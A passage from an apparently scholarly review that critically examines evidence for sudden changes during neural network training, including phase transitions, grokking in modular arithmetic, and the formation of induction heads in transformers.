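Hong and Hong (2025) made a more direct claim of joint, abrupt change in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs (passes through the training text). At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters, and they counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

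Several measures changed between about epochs 230 and 250 in all five runs. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different wrong words peaked and then fell sharply. The researchers also counted correct and wrong words in each stretch of 21 words and calculated the dispersion (the variance of the counts divided by their average). The dispersion of correct words ended well below 1, while that of wrong words rose towards 1. The loss fell smoothly throughout. Hong and Hong argue that simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures can't be a measurement artifact.

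But the measures are much less independent than this suggests. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, regardless of the words around it. The number of correct words in a stretch of 21 words then has average 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so its dispersion is 1 − q. By the same reasoning, the dispersion of wrong words is q.

| Share of correct words | Dispersion of correct words | Dispersion of wrong words |
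|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

This reproduces the main pattern by changing only the share of correct words. A rise in that share would also change the researchers' other measure, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution (the pattern that rare, independent events follow). During the transition, the dispersion of correct words briefly moved back towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as the model crossing a barrier between two stable states, but a temporary increase in errors would have the same effect.

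The number of different wrong words may also peak for a simple reason. There are only 26 single letters but 17,576 three-letter combinations, so a model that starts writing longer words can produce many more wrong ones until it learns which combinations are real.

These points don't explain why the share of correct words changed so quickly. The cause may be that the model generally chose the most probable character each time. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 0.33 to 0.35 while that of a space falls from 0.35 to 0.33, the model will switch from "yo" to "you" wherever the context is the same. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore alter the whole sample. Choosing characters in proportion to their probabilities would help test this, as would measuring properties of the network itself, such as the shape of its loss landscape.

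Five seeds make it unlikely that the change was a fluke of one run. But a cause common to every run, such as a shared way of choosing characters or a scheduled change in the training settings, could still produce a break at the same epoch in all five.

### From one run to an invariant order

Establishing an order requires repeated runs. The OLMo 2 result comes from a single pretraining run. Lubana and colleagues used three seeds, but an average over three runs can show grammar improving first even if the order was different in one of them. If a different order occurred in one run out of ten, there would be a 73% chance that none of three runs would show it. In experiments on in-context learning, models trained with the same recipe but different seeds have learned the parts of a task in different orders.

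Research on children had a similar gap. Fischer and Bullock noted that psychologists had been looking for a common order, so most studies of uneven development could detect only whether children moved through a given sequence at different speeds. The few studies designed to find different orders found them.

Whether an order is universal also depends on how broadly one describes it. Fischer and Bullock imagine a boy who first learns to play the father in pretend games and a girl who first learns to play the mother. Each then learns the other role, and finally how the two interact. The children learn the specific roles in different orders, but both learn one role, then a second, then the relationship between the roles.

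Broad phases may likewise be more consistent than specific abilities in language models. Rivière and colleagues cite a paper by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) whose title reports that phases of model behaviour are consistent across architecture, training data and scale. Comparing different models is the right way to test for a fixed order, but two models could go through the same broad phases and still learn addition and false-belief reasoning in opposite orders.

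## Grokking, late and sudden success on unseen examples

Grokking experiments can't show several abilities appearing together, because each network learns only one task. But the networks are simple enough to analyze in detail, which makes them useful for studying what happens inside a network during a jump.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Their best-known example is division with the numbers 0 to 96. Here 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps around to 1. They trained a small transformer on half of the equations and held back the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it.

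The network answered nearly all its training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-back equations, it improved very little before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. From about step 100 to step 100,000, the loss on these equations rose, meaning the network assigned less and less probability to the correct answers.

How sudden this looks depends on the time axis. The stretch from 100,000 to a million steps takes up only a sixth of the graph on a logarithmic axis, but nine tenths on a linear one. The example is therefore better evidence that success came late than that it came quickly.

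The delay also depends on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects, using 25–30% of the equations for training. In that range, each one-point drop in the percentage lengthened the median time to success by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by about five to eight. With much more data, performance on training and held-back equations improved roughly together.

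### The algorithm inside the network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the change was gradual inside the network by working out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. The transformer had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network's method is easiest to picture as turning around a circle. It converts each number a into the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for the two numbers with the identity

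cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

One circle isn't enough, because with k = 1 an answer that is one too high still scores 0.998. This network mainly used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores −1.97. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

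They used this knowledge to track the algorithm during training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those five frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on held-back pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
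|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm was thus forming for thousands of epochs before the network's answers to held-back pairs improved. During that time, memorised answers still contributed to the output and hid the algorithm, much as a task demand can hide a child's ability. Restricted loss removes that contribution.

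Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The memorised answers and the algorithm both fit the training data, but the algorithm does so with smaller weights, so weight decay pushes the network towards it and eventually removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, their networks did not grok. Weight decay can't explain every case, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

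The finding meets Brainerd's demand for a cause that investigators can measure separately from test scores, and it shows that a long gradual change can precede a jump in accuracy. But during the cleanup, the network's weights shrank and its use of frequencies narrowed much faster than before. A slow build-up can also end in a true discontinuity, as it does in the cusp model. The researchers could not have used these measures to forecast the jump, because they identified the important frequencies from the finished network.

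### A threshold on a smooth error

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced grokking in a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Training moves the model's weights towards those of a hidden rule. The model has no algorithm to assemble and no memorised answers to discard. They counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold.

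Late in training, the loss on training examples and the loss on new examples both shrink exponentially, but the second lags behind. Let λ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If λ is below 1, the loss on new examples is approximately

training loss / (1 − √λ)²

With λ = 0.9, that is about 380 times the training loss. The prediction errors follow a bell curve, so the loss alone determines the accuracy.

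| Loss on new examples, as a multiple of the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

When the loss shrinks at a steady exponential rate, moving from one row to the next always takes the same time. But accuracy rises about 5 points between the first two rows and 43 between the third and fourth. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", because the learner does not change in any special way when its error crosses the threshold.

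They also derived the delay between success on training examples and success on new ones. For a strict threshold, it is approximately

ln(1 / (1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At η = 0.01, a learner with ten examples per input has a delay of about 41 steps. With only 1.1 examples per input (λ = 0.9), the delay is about 56,000 steps. A shortage of data can therefore cause a very long delay without any memorization phase.

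Modular arithmetic fits this account less well. In the linear learner, the loss on new examples can only fall. In Power and colleagues' experiment, it rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, and in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, it stayed high and then dropped suddenly. Measuring loss instead of accuracy therefore doesn't show steady improvement in these experiments.

### Escaping from a poorer solution

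A network could also succeed late on unseen examples because it is stuck. In the cusp model's terms, it would stay in one valley until random disturbances pushed it over the hill into another. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately created this situation in a linear network with three layers of weights and only 170 parameters.

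Their data contained two features that helped predict the answer, one slightly weaker than the other. Training penalised large weights, and in a network this deep, using a feature a little can add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, even when using it fully would reduce the total of the two. A network that ignores the weaker feature can therefore be stable. The researchers put a network in this state by applying a stronger penalty and then relaxing it. The network's state thus depended on its history as well as on the current penalty, which is called hysteresis.

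| Starting point | Epochs until the network used both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 |
| Using only the stronger feature | About 5,500 |
| Using neither feature | More than 10,000, with a long pause at one feature |

The disturbances come from training on random batches of examples, since each batch gives a slightly different estimate of how to change the weights. Smaller batches and larger learning rates make the disturbances stronger. If they have to carry the network over a barrier, the average escape time τ should follow

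ln τ = constant + C × (batch size / learning rate)

where C is a positive number that depends on the height of the barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds for each, and a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in ln τ (R² = 0.991). They kept the batch size at 64, so this experiment didn't test its effect.

A lower learning rate also slows down a network with no barrier to cross. If the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points would still have an R² of about 0.91. The actual fit is better, which favours a barrier, but the high R² is weaker evidence than it looks.

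The slope of the line is also hard to explain. It implies a barrier of about 0.15, but the researchers calculated only 0.003 for the easiest route. They attribute the difference to the shape of the landscape in the network's many other directions. In their formula, however, that shape adds the same amount to ln τ at every noise level, so it would shift the line without making it steeper.

In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network on just 25 examples. The error on new examples stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, much as in grokking. But they had again started the network in the poorer state. Networks that grok usually start from random weights, and this network had no such delay when it started from random weights in the main experiment. The results show that a barrier can cause a grokking-like delay, but they don't show that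 ordinary training leaves networks behind one.

### Whether modular arithmetic has a barrier

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is like vapour turning to water. In such a first-order transition, a system has two distinct states and switches to the second when it becomes as favourable as the first. They analysed two-layer networks on two tasks, including modular addition. With more training data or less training noise, each neuron gains access to a new state in which it responds to a useful feature of the task. For a while, some neurons are in the new state and others in the old, like droplets in vapour.

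A first-order transition in this sense doesn't require the network's score to jump. The network's output combines many neurons, so its performance can change gradually even if each neuron changes abruptly. In the calculation for modular addition, the error falls by about 30% over the whole mixed phase.

Rubin and colleagues' theory also describes the state a network reaches under given conditions, not how long it takes to get there. It therefore doesn't address the delay in Power and colleagues' network, which improved after hundreds of thousands of steps with the same training data. The theory leaves out the gap between performance on training examples and on unseen ones, although Rubin and colleagues report simulations with limited data in which the gap appears and neurons learn the same features.

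Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, concluded by contrast that no barrier separates memorising from generalising networks. They studied a one-layer transformer on arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at 67, and estimated how many settings of its weights give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. A barrier would make settings with low training loss and middling test accuracy unusually rare, but they were not unusually rare on the two tasks that networks could learn. Settings that generalised well were also far more numerous than those that only memorised.

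They compare the delay to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly stiffens before its molecules can settle into an orderly arrangement, and then rearranges very slowly. Similarly, training lowers the loss so fast that the network ends up among the memorising settings, where the remaining training signal is weak. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) builds on this account, noting that ordinary training stays in the memorising region for a long time even though better solutions are accessible.

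However, a count of settings does not show whether training can get from one to another. There may be many settings at every intermediate test accuracy and still no path connecting them. Zhang and colleagues reduce hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, so a barrier could lie in a direction that their map doesn't include. Their evidence is against the most obvious kind of barrier, one between low and high test accuracy.

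They also built a training method, WanD, that explores the possible weights more widely and almost eliminates the delay. The delay shrank because the network fitted its training examples later. It still took about 2,000 steps to generalise, the same as with the usual method.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used a standard test from physics to try to settle whether grokking is a true transition or only a steep change. They trained transformers on modular addition with different moduli (the numbers at which the sums wrap around) and different shares of the equations, with 50 seeds per combination. They then measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions. As the system gets larger, a true transition should get sharper and the variation between runs near it should keep growing, whereas that variation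 should level off if the change is only steep.

With larger moduli, the change around a training share of about 40% became sharper. A curve that keeps growing fit the variation between runs much better than one that levels off, but the strongest comparison used only six moduli and one simple levelling-off curve. Two stable states should produce two peaks, but when Bi and colleagues plotted the individual runs for the two largest moduli near the transition, each distribution had only one. They leave open whether the change is a jump or a continuous transition with a sharp corner, like the one in percolation theory. Like Rubin and colleagues, they studied where networks end up, so we can infer little from their result about the moment when a single run groks.

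### One name for several phenomena

Some of these accounts explain different things. Nanda and colleagues describe what forms inside a network, while Rubin and colleagues describe which solution it eventually settles on. A network could build its algorithm gradually and still settle on it only above a certain amount of data. Rubin and colleagues conflict most clearly with Zhang and colleagues, over a barrier in modular arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the disagreement probably comes from differences in the networks and training data.

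Other differences are harder to explain with a single mechanism. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models that have no layers of neurons where an algorithm could form. The loss on new examples falls throughout training in the linear learner but rises first in modular division. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct mechanisms that look alike from the outside.

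In many cases, grokking depends on the size of the network's weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traces it to a mismatch between training loss and test loss as the weights grow. A network with large weights can fit the training examples well, but it does well on new examples only when its weights are in a middle range. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this idea to make networks grok on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate grokking on algorithmic data.

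*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that a delay occurs only if the memorising solution has much larger weights than the general one. In its experiments, all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked. On a task where the answer depends on whether a few binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones, networks succeeded on training and new examples at the same time, as predicted. But with WanD, Zhang and colleagues found networks that generalised while their weights kept growing, so networks can reach a general solution without their weights shrinking.

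Grokking probably has several mechanisms. In networks trained on modular addition, the best-supported account is that a general algorithm forms gradually but only starts to determine the answers late in training. This account is consistent with fast but continuous growth, and nobody has yet shown that such a network has two stable states.

### Grokking during pretraining

In the original experiments, networks saw the same few thousand equations repeatedly. A language model in pretraining sees most of its text about once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

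Li and colleagues had to change the definition of grokking. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by the model's benchmark scores after a little instruction tuning. They compared 10,000 pieces of training text with 10,000 test questions in each of four areas, including mathematics and code. The model memorised different groups of text at different times and succeeded on related questions later. The delay was longer for text that had taken longer to memorise. They call this local grokking because the model did not improve on everything at once.

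This is a much looser sense of grokking. A model's loss on a piece of text can become low before the model trains on it, because the model has learned from similar text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. The delay could also mean only that answering mathematics questions is harder than predicting mathematical text.

Their evidence for sudden jumps is even weaker. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, so a change lasting up to about a tenth of pretraining could look instantaneous. They also focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly, and grouped them by the checkpoint from which its answers stayed correct. This grouping means the model got every question in a group wrong at the previous checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump from 0 to 100% even if the model's ability improved gradually.

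Li and colleagues' measurements inside the model are more informative. After the loss on a piece of text had levelled off, the text's route through the experts kept changing. Routes for different texts became more alike, and the selection of experts for each text became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark scores. These results suggest that a model can keep reorganizing while its loss stays level, as happened in modular addition. The correlations are weak evidence that the reorganization caused the better scores, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate across ten checkpoints.

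The long delay is probably the part of grokking least likely to carry over to language models, because it shrinks or disappears when a network has plenty of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, the losses on training and held-back pairs stayed close together, but both still dropped sharply partway through training. A sudden drop can therefore occur without a memorization phase, so language models may still learn some things suddenly even if pretraining shows no classic grokking.

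## The onset of in-context learning during training

Early in training, ordinary language models, which see most of their training text only once, also suddenly become much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. This is probably the best understood jump in language models, because researchers can find the mechanism behind it, the induction head, inside the network and watch it form.

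### How an induction head works

A transformer processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position, a head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A token's weight depends on how well a query computed at the current position matches a key computed at that token's position.

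An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head puts nearly all its attention weight on the previous token, so it adds to each position a record of the token before it. In the text "Ada Lovell met Tom and Ada", with each word as one token, the position of "Lovell" receives a record of "Ada".

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | None |
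| 2 | Lovell | Follows "Ada" |
| 3 | met | Follows "Lovell" |
| 4 | Tom | Follows "met" |
| 5 | and | Follows "Tom" |
| 6 | Ada | Follows "and" |

At position 6, the induction head's query matches the record "follows Ada" at position 2, so the head puts most of its attention weight there and makes "Lovell" more probable as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs with a name that never appeared in the training text.

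An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because its heads can compare only the tokens themselves, and nothing about the word "Lovell" shows that "Ada" came before it.

To identify induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, so that nothing it has memorised can help. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. This prefix-matching score describes attention inside the network and doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct, so it meets Brainerd's demand for a separately measurable cause.

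### A jump in a difference between losses

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, averaged over many texts. This difference was less than 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 after about 5 billion tokens and then stayed constant. The 450 extra tokens of context then made the correct token about 49% more probable, up from at most about 16%. Induction heads formed between those two points in training.

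Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses and involves no right or wrong answers. The choice of positions doesn't explain it either, since before the change, loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it kept falling well beyond that point.

A difference between losses can mislead in another way, because it also rises if predictions near the start of a text get worse. In small models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased this difference. But the models' overall loss improved during the window. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, and this was the only time the fall sped up again, which left a visible bump in the curve. A change in one narrow skill, such as arithmetic, would hardly show in an average over so many tokens.

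The snapshots show how abrupt the change was more clearly for small models than for larger ones. The researchers saved a snapshot of each small model about every 50 million tokens, so dozens fall within the window, and a rise that spans the window passes through many intermediate values. They saved the larger models only when the number of training steps had doubled, for example at about 2.1 billion tokens and then at 4.3 billion or more. Most of the window lies between two of these snapshots, so the larger models could have changed gradually or all at once.

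The improvement was also about the same size in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Since much smaller models make the same jump in this kind of in-context learning, it is hard to use that jump to explain emergent abilities in larger models. Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt is a narrower ability, and it may well continue to improve with size.

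### Whether the heads cause the improvement

Two things that appear at the same time may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

new key = s × current key + (1 − s) × previous key

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single head can now find the token after "Ada" without an earlier head's record. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, which they had otherwise hardly done, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual.

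The researchers also switched off individual heads in small models. In models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from the induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models that also had the usual layers that process each token separately, and the researchers did not run this test on the full-scale models.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. Another such head matched sentences that followed the same pattern, giving about 65% of its attention to the right places. This suggests that induction heads could support several abilities, but the examples come from hand-picked heads. Other kinds of head that combine information across layers might also form during the window. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox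 and Schneider, 2025) cites research in which a different set of heads accounted for most of the learning from examples.

Induction heads are therefore well established as the cause of the jump in small attention-only models. In large models, the evidence is mainly the timing and the resemblance to small models. The researchers trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the results can't show how much the timing varies by chance.

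### Ten runs at each size

Baherwani and colleagues studied that variation in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They gave the models four tasks, each with a single prompt:

- copying the last item of a repeated string
- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person in a sentence about John and Mary

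An ability counted as present once the model ranked the correct token first. Larger models learned the copying task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs, and some small models never learned it.

Ranking a token first is an all-or-nothing criterion, so it could make gradual learning look sudden. To check this, Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This is good evidence that the criterion did not create the whole jump, but a plot of probability can still hide early progress. If the probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, the loss falls from 10.8 to 4.6, more than halfway to zero, but the plotted curve barely rises.

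Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures in a model with 125 million parameters. Accuracy rose slightly later than the average rank of the correct token, because accuracy gives no credit for moving that token from 50,257th place to second. But the rank, the prefix-matching score and the attention heads' direct contribution to the answer all changed abruptly at about the same time. The scoring rule therefore slightly affects when the jump appears but does not cause it.

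The spacing of the checkpoints is a more serious problem. After step 512, Pythia has checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. That is nearly as long as the window in which in-context learning improved in the earlier study. A rise between two neighbouring checkpoints is fast compared with a run of 143,000 steps, but it could still have passed through every intermediate level.

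Learning also looks more sudden when it is measured with a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model succeeded on different copying prompts at different points in training, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Different prompts did rely on some of the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, about 23% of the heads that mattered most for either of two prompts mattered for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn separately when to do so, which would mean that the distinction between competence and performance applies even to this simple skill.

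### Supplying the attention pattern

To find out what was missing before the jump, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. They then copied attention weights from the later checkpoint into heads of the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this for the 16 heads that had the largest individual effects recovered most of the increase in the probability of the correct token.

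The earlier model could evidently already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. But in a copying task, the right place is where the answer is, so the transplanted attention weights come close to identifying it. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. A stricter test would choose the heads on one set of prompts and replace their attention weights on another.

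An artificial task allowed more control. A one-layer transformer received 16 random binary digits and had to produce 16 more. Each output depended on whether three particular input digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the model had to learn which three. Its loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply each time it learned another output. In the drop examined most closely, two attention heads narrowed their attention to the relevant digits at the same moment. Models trained with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

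When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct digits, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant digits per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it. The slow part of training was therefore learning which digits to attend to.

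This task is unusually likely to produce jumps, though. If a model knows two of the three relevant digits, the unknown third is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so knowing the other two doesn't improve its guess. Only the complete set helps, and there are 560 possible sets of three digits and 12,870 of eight. In text, knowing some of the relevant words usually does improve a prediction.

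In another experiment, which did not depend on this feature, models had to predict rows of coloured cells, each of which depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows lengthened the period without progress and made the eventual improvement more abrupt. When the researchers again supplied the right attention pattern, that period shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. They caution that in both tasks the right place to attend depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to find it from the content of the text.

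### Why the loss stays level before it drops

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a theory of the plateau before induction heads form. Their models were trained on sequences of ten symbols, where the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next one and these probabilities differ between sequences. The models first learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence. Much later, they abruptly learned to use which symbols had followed which, and this required an induction head.

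Two numbers largely determine the change: δ, how strongly the earlier head favours the previous symbol, and β, how strongly the later head favours matching records. Near the start, the loss is approximately

L₀ − c₁δ − c₂β − c₃δβ

where L₀ is the loss at the level stretch and the c's are positive constants. The last term represents the benefit of having both heads, and it is negligible while δ and β are close to zero. A good record of the previous symbol is of little use if no head reads it, and a head that looks for records is of little use if there are none.

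Training gets past this point because c₁ and c₂ are small but not zero. For example, the next symbol is slightly more likely than average to be the one just before the current symbol, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little on its own. β and δ therefore grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. Gibson and colleagues tested this by removing the regularity that made δ useful on its own. As they had predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, because its growth now depended on β growing first.

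The loss eventually drops steeply because of how a head converts match scores into weights. In a simplified case, suppose one token out of 1,000 has the matching record and its score exceeds the others by β. The head gives it a weight of

e^β / (e^β + 999)

| Match score β | Weight on the matching token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 11 | 98% |

This is the Rasch curve from research on test scores, with β as the ability and the logarithm of 999, about 6.9, as the difficulty. As β grows steadily, the weight stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply, but it passes through every value in between. Gibson and colleagues are therefore right to say only that the drop in loss "appears discontinuous".

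In their theory, the loss also slopes gently downward all the way to the steep part, so the network doesn't have to wait for a chance disturbance that carries it over a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner, by contrast, built a barrier into their small network to produce a delay like that in grokking. Simpler solutions may still slow the network down, and *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* presents evidence that they do in a similar task.

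### Predicting when the heads form

If the change follows from gradual growth, its timing should be predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models on English text with different batch sizes (the number of text passages per training step) and context lengths (the number of tokens in each passage). They estimated that induction heads begin to form after

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

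steps, where B is the batch size and C is the context length. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps and 46 million tokens. With 512 passages of the same length, it gives about 780 steps but about 410 million tokens. Larger batches thus bring the heads earlier in steps and later in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and three seeds gave very similar results in each of six configurations.

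Predicted and observed onsets, both counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Converting steps to tokens multiplies both by the same B × C, which varied enormously between runs, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted steps poorly. The formula also leaves out other influences. For the small models in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", it predicts an onset at about 370 million tokens, several times too early. One possible reason is that the size of their training updates was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

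The close agreement between seeds may be compatible with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head's attention began to match the pattern. For Pythia's settings, their formula puts this at about step 400, when the checkpoints are still close together. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the whole model correctly answered a particular prompt. A basic induction head could form at a predictable time in every run, while whatever else a harder prompt requires develops later and less predictably. Consistent with this, even the smaller models learned early to complete a repeated word, the task closest to what an induction head does.

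Results on context length also appear to conflict. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads form later with longer contexts, as Gibson and colleagues' theory also predicts. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads formed after fewer training steps with longer contexts. They explain that a longer passage of real text makes the match harder to find but also contains more repetitions, giving the model more to learn from at each step. When training was measured in tokens, longer contexts delayed the heads in their experiments too.

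### Stages in the geometry of the loss

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without deciding in advance which abilities to test. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how freely a network's weights can vary without raising its loss. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε decreases.

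For example, if the loss rises with the square of a single weight, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the permitted range 10 times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the range becomes only about 3 times smaller, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A higher λ therefore means that the network's solution depends on more of its weights or is more sensitive to them.

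The idea that λ should reveal stages comes from Bayesian statistics, where a learner that has seen n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.00 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 1.99 and a λ of 20. The learner favours the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples, then switches suddenly to the complex one. Ordinary training instead adjusts one set of weights step by step, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two processes is not yet understood.

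They estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, and put a stage boundary wherever λ briefly levelled off.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Which token usually follows the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
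| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

These are stages in a weaker sense than Piaget's. A boundary marks a pause between periods of change, so the method would divide any curve with pauses into stages, even a smooth one. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve has to be to count as a pause. Stages 3 and 4 together take up about a fifth of the run, which is hardly sudden. They look more sudden on a logarithmic time axis, where they take up little more space than the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the earlier study.

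Stage 5 takes up about two thirds of the run, and in three of five seeds the method split it in two. The stage might reflect a real change in how the model works or only noise in the estimates, which was high late in training. The list of known changes was certainly incomplete. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on the same model and found a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. But that structure began to develop in stages 2 and 3, so it doesn't explain stage 5.

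The measurements inside the network are more informative than the stage boundaries. The heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to connect to each other during stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's answers had measurably changed. As in grokking, gradual preparation came before the visible improvement. λ fell during stage 3, which suggests that the network became simpler while acquiring part of a new mechanism. Existing theories don't account for this.

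The first four stages occurred in the same order in all five seeds. The mechanism explains part of this order, since an induction head in this architecture can't work until another head records the previous token. But the model with mixed keys acquired in-context learning without that step, so the order comes from the architecture rather than from in-context learning itself.

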